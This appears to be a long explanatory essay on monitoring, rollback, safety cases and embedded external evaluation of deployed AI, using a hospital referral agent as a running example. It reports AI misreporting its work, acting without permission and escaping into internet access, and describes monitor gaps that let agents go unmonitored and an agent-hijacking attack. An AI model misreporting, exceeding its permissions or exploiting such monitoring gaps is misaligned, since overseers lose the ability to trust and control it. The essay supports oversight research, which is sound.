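| Incident review | How a fault got past every check and reached a patient | The hospital, the software firm and the model's developer, which each have part of the record |
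| Correction | Whether a remedy works in the conditions that produced the fault | Whoever controls the faulty part |
| Renewed testing | What else the correction changed | The software firm, with doctors to mark the results |
| Rollback or withdrawal | Whether the hospital can still manage without the agent | A named manager who doesn't need the firm's consent |

No single party can handle the whole process of monitoring a released system and acting on what is found. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that a developer's staff have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see failures that don't arise in controlled tests. For example, a hospital using a model finds out what happened to the patient but can't examine the model's activations.

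### Starting small

Suppose the hospital gives the agent a random 1% of its letters for a week, then 10% for two weeks, then all of them. The first stage covers 700 letters and the second 14,000. An error that affects one letter in 1,000 has a 50% chance of occurring in the first stage and is almost certain to occur in the second. For an error that affects one in 10,000, the chances are about 7% and 75%. The letters have to be a random sample, because an agent that did well at the clinic with the tidiest letters might do badly elsewhere.

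These figures hold only if somebody recognises each error when it happens. If a referral wrongly classed as routine is discovered only when the patient returns two months later, the hospital will have finished both trial stages before it learns of the first mistake. An agent that makes 10 serious errors a day at full scale would make about 600 in those two months, compared with about six at 1% of that scale. Each stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, unless doctors check the referrals sooner.

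*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends research on this kind of gradual release for AI's harm to users' mental health, which develops slowly. It compares the approach to a clinical trial.

Developers also stage their releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes with no live internet access. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. An error during internal use can therefore do more damage than one after public release, even though fewer people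 are involved.

Cancelling a release is relatively easy, because no customer depends on the model yet. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

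### Nine true alarms and 200 false ones

Suppose the agent is in full use and makes 10 serious errors in a day's 10,000 cases, a rate at the limit of what its 3,000 clean tests allowed. The software firm adds a monitor that checks each referral before the booking goes out. The monitor catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other referrals. Each day it produces

$$0.9 \times 10 = 9 \text{ true alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 200 \text{ false alarms}$$

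Only about one alarm in 23 is real, because serious errors, like cases of sepsis, are rare. Checking the alarms may still be worthwhile. If each check takes six minutes, the alarms take 21 hours a day, or three clerks working seven hours each, while checking every letter would take 1,000 hours a day.

When there are too few clerks to check every alarm, a more sensitive monitor can result in fewer errors being found. One clerk can check 70 of the 209 alarms a day, which will include about three real errors if the clerk picks at random. Suppose a less sensitive setting flags only 60% of errors but wrongly flags only 0.4% of the other referrals. It produces 46 alarms a day, so the clerk can check them all and find six errors. The firm therefore can't choose the best setting without knowing how many people will check the alarms.

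The clerks also have to read the alarms properly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can become a formality if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They suggest making reviewers of high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words. This would probably help, but each check would take longer. The hospital could measure the clerks' attention by planting a few known errors among the alarms and counting how many they catch.

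Checking alarms also shows whether the agent is getting worse. If its errors doubled to 20 a day, the total number of alarms would rise only from about 209 to 218. False alarms vary by more than that from day to day, so the hospital would have to count alarms for over two weeks to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. Confirmed errors, though, would rise from nine a day to 18. If the hospital treated 15 or more in a day as a warning, it would have a 79% chance of noticing on the first day. This rule would give a false warning about once every 24 days. Requiring two such days in a row would reduce that to about once every 20 months.

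The error that the monitor misses each day is much harder to study, because it is somewhere among nearly 9,800 unflagged letters. If doctors checked 100 of those letters at random every day, they would find a missed error about once every three months. It would therefore take years to confirm from real cases that the monitor catches 90% of errors.

Developers have far more activity to monitor, and they automate most of the review. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they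 establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

A rule that stops the whole system works only if false alarms are rare. If the hospital stopped the agent for half an hour at each of 209 alarms, the agent would hardly ever run. Holding one booking for a few hours does little harm, so the hospital can tolerate many more false alarms if it holds only the flagged bookings.

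It could also have a second program screen the alarms. If that program dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, the clerks would get about 29 alarms a day, eight or nine of them real. But if the program tended to misread the same letters as the agent, it would dismiss more than 5% of the true alarms. The Singapore Consensus raises a related concern that, as developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, their staff may struggle to understand and verify how the oversight works.

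### Whose records these are

The agent's logs contain patients' medical letters. If every hospital sent its logs to the model's developer, the developer could find faults too rare for any one hospital to notice, but it would also hold a large collection of private records. A hospital that sent only counts of confirmed errors would protect its patients' privacy better, but the developer couldn't tell what in a letter had caused an error. Removing names isn't always enough, because a description of a rare disease may identify the patient. A reasonable compromise is to keep the letters at the hospital and let the developer's engineers examine particular cases there.

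Deleting logs early protects privacy but can make an investigation impossible. If the hospital deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't trace an error discovered 60 days later. Anthropic could discover its three breaches only because it still had transcripts from months earlier.

OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts from training runs in a form nobody can alter, such as write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Keeping patients' letters that way forever would be hard to justify. The hospital could instead base the retention period on how long the slowest harm it wants to trace would take to appear.

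### Harms that appear late, and harms that must not happen once

Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing a deployed system as a statistical problem. The auditor estimates the risk that the system is violating a stated requirement, even though the right answers may arrive late or never. The requirement must be clear before the auditor can do this. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, in which the two sides applied different definitions of fairness to the same data. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program's false-positive rates differed by race, while the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group.

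The hospital has a similar choice about what to count as a serious error. It could count cases of harm to patients, but that count may be months late. A count of referrals that a doctor would have made differently is ready within days, though it leaves out any mistake the doctors would have made too. It makes sense to keep both counts and use the quicker one for daily decisions.

Kasneci and Kasneci are most concerned about failures that also weaken people's ability to notice them. They describe a gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence supports, which widens while the system works well. Suppose the clerks overrule the agent 40 times a day in March and 10 times a day in November. The agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped checking. The override count can't distinguish these explanations, but planting errors and recording whether the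 clerks catch them could.

Monitoring can't be the main protection against a harm that would be unacceptable even once. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

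Monitoring can still provide evidence about such harms if developers count failed attempts. If safeguards stop 99 attempts out of 100, a developer that records only successful attempts discards nearly all its evidence. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's guidelines on this point. He thinks an incident should count once a model intends or attempts something, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. But counting blocked attempts would provide little evidence about kinds of attack that the safeguards don't recognise.

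### Testing again after a change

Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers seldom have time to retrain a model when monitoring reveals a fault in a live system. The software firm might instead add an instruction to send every letter in an unfamiliar format to a clerk. The instruction could fix the fault but overload the clerks, or it could make the agent treat a slightly unusual old letter as unfamiliar.

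The firm can check for side effects with little extra work by running the corrected agent on the 3,000 letters that doctors have already marked. If the agent makes a different choice on 40 of them, doctors need to examine only those 40, because the old marks still apply to the rest. This shows how the correction affects familiar letters, but the firm needs newly marked letters to find out whether it works on the new format.

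Incidents are also a good source of new tests. OpenAI found that when its long-running model did better on tests based on real failures, the model also behaved more safely in use. Such tests can gradually become less useful if developers train models on them.

The hospital still has to decide how much testing each change requires. Littlewood's cautious rule, to start counting again from zero, would require as much new evidence for a small improvement as for a new system. A fixed timetable could miss a risky change made just after a review. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI considers updating the safety reports on its most capable models every six months and also revises them when further training or new integrations raise the risk.

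In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal authority since 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

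A plan for the referral agent could cover new letter formats, for example by requiring 500 marked letters in each format with no serious errors. By the rule of three, that would put the serious error rate for that format below 0.6%. The plan could not sensibly cover children's referrals, because they are a new use. It also could not cover the developer's next model, because nobody can describe that change in advance. This is a serious limitation for a firm that builds on another company's model. Even if the agent doesn't legally count as a medical device, the hospital could put a similar plan in its contract and require notice before the underlying model changes.

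People also discover faults in medical devices after approval. Lee and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall can simply mean a software correction, as it did for Waymo. The 6% of devices with a recall isn't a failure rate, because it leaves out undiscovered faults and the newest devices had been in use only briefly.

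Data on harm are even less complete. In npj Digital Medicine the same year, Babic and colleagues linked fewer than 1,000 adverse-event reports to more than 800 AI devices over 14 years, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The FDA's database doesn't record how often people use each device, so a device with no reports may simply have few users. A reporting system designed for devices that break is also unlikely to reveal that a model has slowly become less accurate for one group of patients.

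### Stopping a system and undoing what it did

Developers can stop a system very quickly if they have prepared to do so. In November OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got limited internet access through a network fault on 20 September.

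The person who has to authorise a stop may be asleep or unsure, so under OpenAI's guidelines a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The hospital could do the same for bookings by sending flagged letters back to the clerks whenever no reviewer responds.

Rolling back the software doesn't undo what it has done. If the agent overlooked the urgency mark on 500 letters a day for a week, 3,500 patients would still be in the wrong queue after the hospital restored the old version. To find them, the hospital would need a record of which version handled each letter. Developers have the same problem when one model helps to train another. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants training systems to make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and answers it scored.

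The hospital also needs something to roll back to. The developer may have retired the older model, leaving clerks as the alternative. If a clerk takes three minutes over a letter, 10,000 letters a day require 500 hours of work, or about 70 people. A hospital that has dismissed most of its clerks may keep a faulty agent running because it has no other way to handle the letters. The hospital could reduce this risk by permanently having clerks process a small random share of letters, which would also provide an up-to-date comparison with the agent.

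### Why nobody can recall released weights

The loop works only if the developer, or a company it supplies, controls the computers that run the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can remove the download page, but it can't delete the copies, see how people use them or make anyone install a correction. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. The Singapore Consensus therefore describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible.

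A developer can rely on a claim about what outsiders can get out of a model at a given date only if it can restrict access once the claim no longer holds. Restricting access later doesn't help once the weights are published, so a claim made before their release has to allow for every future improvement in prompts, tools and training. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to test what people could achieve by deliberately retraining the model for harm. It regards careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, because people can't simply unlock something the model never learned.

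The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A capability that companies now monitor closely may therefore be available without monitoring within a year. For this reason, the document places more emphasis than its 2025 version did on preparing society for failures and misuse, for example by patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

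Published weights also have advantages for the hospital. It could run the referral agent on its own computers, keep patients' letters in the building and return to an old version at any time. No developer could change the model without telling the hospital. But the hospital would have to find out about newly discovered faults and install any corrections itself.

### Safety cases over a system's life

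A safety case written once, at release, will soon be out of date if the system keeps changing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for the most advanced AI are mostly of this kind. British engineers, who have used safety cases since the nuclear industry introduced them in 1965, start writing one when development begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. An influential framework for AI covers only a "deployment window", and its argument that a model is safe to release is based on tests of the finished model.

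Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety with aviation, where the case that an aircraft is safe rests on engineering decisions throughout its development and only partly on the absence of crashes in test flights. They want AI safety cases to include earlier decisions, such as whether to filter weapons-related material out of the training data or build a model whose reasoning is harder to read. A named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They warn that without such a process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

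A narrower safety case is easier to produce. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes building on the safety frameworks that companies already have. For a current system, the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and argue that the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable system, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Each case covers one version of the system and one decision, so a reviewer can check it before the decision is due.

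A safety case can also remain useful after release. AISI describes a response team consulting it to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough for a new problem. AISI also defends incomplete "sketches" of safety cases as building blocks for full ones.

The aviation comparison only partly supports the critics. Engineers know why an aircraft's design makes it strong, but AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model behave well, so tests of the finished model may be the best evidence they have. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for advanced AI. Their worked example uses evidence from published research, not from the records of a single real system.

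Events since March have strengthened the argument about timing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to have a deployment window. It is also harder to argue that AI systems are not capable of dangerous cyber attacks now that GPT-6.2 Astra has solved AISI's hardest cyber range.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, accepts part of this. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

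Under the guidelines, several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and any of them could veto the run. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises tests and decide what rate would block progress. Mowshowitz thinks adopting all the guidelines would be far better than current practice, but that even this wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

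The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they exclude both internal and external deployment. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, concentrated on release and said less about training. By November OpenAI was reviewing models and safeguards at every stage, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. But separate reviews can still miss a connection between stages unless someone maintains a single argument that covers every stage.

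In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive and president said that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the two executives would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. The threshold would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The executives don't say in the proposal who would enforce the thresholds.

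The hospital can keep its safety case valid for longer by choosing a warning sign to monitor for each assumption and making someone responsible for it. If the case assumes that incoming letters resemble the test letters, the hospital should log how many arrive in formats that the test didn't include. The software firm might have to test again once these reach 0.1% of a day's letters, which is 10 letters. The hospital would then notice the new electronic format long before it made up 5% of letters and caused 500 errors a day.

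## Outside evaluators: what access and independence allow them to find

When too many letters arrive in a new format, the software firm has to test the referral agent again and tell the hospital the result. The hospital could ask an outside evaluator to check what the firm reports. How much the evaluator can confirm depends on what the firm and the model's developer let it see, and on whether it is independent enough to publish findings they dislike.

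### Four levels of access

An evaluator with no special arrangement can still test the public product and its safeguards, as any customer could, and this is enough to find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The attacker could have impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI had also had early access, which helped it understand the system.

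A pre-release interface lets an evaluator send inputs to a model checkpoint, sometimes with the safeguards off, and test claims about dangerous capabilities while the developer can still delay the release. Some evaluators get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. The longer period lets them design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong.

Access to a model's internals helps evaluators assess claims about why it behaves well. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made this case in 2024. By May 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had given Apollo Research (2026) a more urgent reason to want such access. An evaluator who can change the model's activations can check how much a good result depends on this awareness, as Gurnee and colleagues did. But giving outsiders access to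 internals also gives thieves another way to steal the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for remote evaluations that protect both the evaluator and the developer's data.

Embedded assessment can test claims about the company itself, such as whether its monitors cover all of its agents. METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 produced an example. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to misclassify traffic from its internal agents, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning the model would not have exposed it, because the fault was in the software around the model.

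For the referral agent, the levels would work out roughly like this:

| Access | A question the evaluator could answer | A question it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | Does the agent obey an instruction hidden in a letter? | Will the next version obey it? |
| Pre-release interface | Can an attacker get the next version to release a patient's record? | Does it refuse only because it recognises a test? |
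| Model internals | Does the refusal depend on recognising a test? | Does the firm's monitor check every booking? |
| Embedded assessment | Does the monitor check every booking, and does anybody read its alarms? | Do the hospital's clerks still check the agent's choices? |

Embedded evaluators don't automatically have the other kinds of access. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for example, couldn't run the main model involved.

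### Seven choices in designing an embedded assessment

In a September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator must make. Most of the team works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy.

| Choice | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, alignment of the models | All three, at a minimum |
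| Information gathering | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Settle all of them in advance |
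| Public disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body for the most serious unresolved concerns |

They also recommend that a developer give evaluators any further information they ask for, unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. The case for a continuous presence is that developers keep changing their models, tools and permissions, so a review is soon out of date. In an emergency, the escalation procedure would matter more than the quarterly reports.

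Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, but other industries have ways of handling this. Banks give the European Central Bank's inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to their systems, and some senior American bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they have supervised until a year has passed. Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over the report its security consultant had written. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this kind of risk by refusing them.

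One protection that Charnock and colleagues mention is an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause would make even a favourable report less convincing. The formula for a clean test result would have to multiply the chance of revealing a flaw by the chance that an unfavourable finding gets published. Suppose a flaw was 20% likely beforehand and the evaluator had a 90% chance of finding it. If the public then hears of no flaw, the probability of a flaw falls to 2.4% when every unfavourable finding is published, but only to about 12% when the developer quietly stops half of them. An exit clause does less damage if people know that a review began and was called off, since that would itself be a warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend a much stricter arrangement, in which the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive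 information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. Both researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

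The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents act unmonitored or bypass restrictions. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose those redactions, although they said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October. The review covered the monitoring system only as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so it had grown by the time of publication. The review is therefore strong evidence that the July system had vulnerabilities, but weak evidence about the October system.

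It also leaves open how many flaws the researchers missed. When two people search independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate. Suppose one finds eight flaws and the other six, and four are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's flaws, so we might guess that the second searcher found half of all the flaws. The total would then be 12, of which the two have found 10. The estimate will usually be too low, because some flaws are hard for everybody to find. But it would give readers of a public summary some idea of how many were missed, even when the flaws themselves have to stay secret.

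### What Altman promised and what OpenAI agreed to

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, both mentioned earlier; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals.

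| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably a further review of monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access |
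| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI also approves participating staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

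Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. METR and Redwood didn't have that right over redactions in the summer, so the November terms are better on this point.

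The critics have a strong case on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessments' scopes are very narrow. She said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

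OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. ITPro reports that OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

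This reply is reasonable for a pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, since an employee doesn't need approval to talk to most colleagues. The restriction also affects what assessors can find. An assessor who could read internal discussions might have noticed that news of the agents' message board hadn't reached the leaders of incident response. One who could speak only to people OpenAI had chosen would have needed it to choose people who could reveal this. Mowshowitz's view seems fair. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge.

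Even with very good access, assessors would find some questions hard to answer. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use. If all six of its people each read 100 records of agents' work a day for four months, and did nothing else, they would get through about 51,000. If they found no attempts, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 17,000. At a company whose agents produced 100,000 such records a day, that could still mean about six attempts a day. Apollo will therefore have to rely heavily on automated searches, perhaps including OpenAI's own monitors, and the strength of its conclusion will depend on how well those work.

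### How far Anthropic has carried out its pledge

Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer. Anthropic then promised an ongoing arrangement in September. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

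A further METR review at Anthropic was already under way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how quickly new risks might appear.

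METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

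ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but thinks the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His argument has some merit, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks METR was studying. But the same argument would justify redacting almost any evidence about how research is speeding up, and only Anthropic and METR can judge whether Anthropic applied it fairly.

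McCandlish also said that METR's review began well before the September pledge and is separate from the work of the evaluators Anthropic promised. So by Anthropic's account in November, the review doesn't count towards the pledge. He didn't say who those evaluators would be or when they would start.

The access led to a disagreement that outsiders could not have reached on their own. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report on its models' risks, using a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This suggests some independence, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably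 have left it out.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how evaluators behave when an unfavourable report would harm their own interests comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year of the two-year experiment, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of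 their readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants then polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

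Because Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, differences between plants are unlikely to explain the results. But the experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

A Gujarat auditor who reported the truth risked losing next year's contract. METR and Transluce face a different form of this conflict of interest. Developers don't pay them for these reviews, but they need the developers to give them access again. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a developer can use future access as leverage over a current evaluation. Paying evaluators from a central fund would help those that depend on developers' fees, but it would not reduce this leverage.

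Random assignment would stop an evaluator's chance of the next job from depending on what it had just published. If a neutral body randomly drew one of three qualified evaluators for each review, each would have a one-in-three chance every time. Finding three is difficult because few organisations can do this work. They also specialise, so a lottery might send experts on model internals to review incident response. The developer would also have to give up its veto over who evaluates it. At present, OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who enter its offices.

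Repeat measurements would be harder to use with AI systems. A technician can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but an AI developer may have changed the model by the time a second evaluator arrives, and the first evaluator's evidence may be confidential. Planting known faults would be a workable substitute. A developer's board could have someone hide ten flaws in a copy of the monitoring system and count how many the evaluators find and report. This would test the evaluators' skill as well as their honesty, though they might search harder if they knew flaws had been planted.

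Other parts of the result probably don't transfer to AI. The Gujarat auditors were comparing a number with a legal limit, so a false reading was easy to define. An AI evaluator has to judge what to look at and how much doubt to express, and could favour a developer without writing anything false. The plants also had to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish them for bad results, which helps explain why more honest reports led to cleaner air. An AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can respond to an honest report by not inviting them again. The gains from reform might also be smaller, because the experiment began with auditors who were falsifying readings on a large scale, and the evidence about AI evaluators shows nothing comparable.

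Critics have so far documented conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence in its AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, which leaves out recent employees, past consultants and people considering a job offer. One member of the METR team at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "No" to the standard's question. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

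Ownership can create conflicts too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire will now study the models of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, from the inside. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which may be useful to OpenAI's researchers but gives the public little independent assurance.

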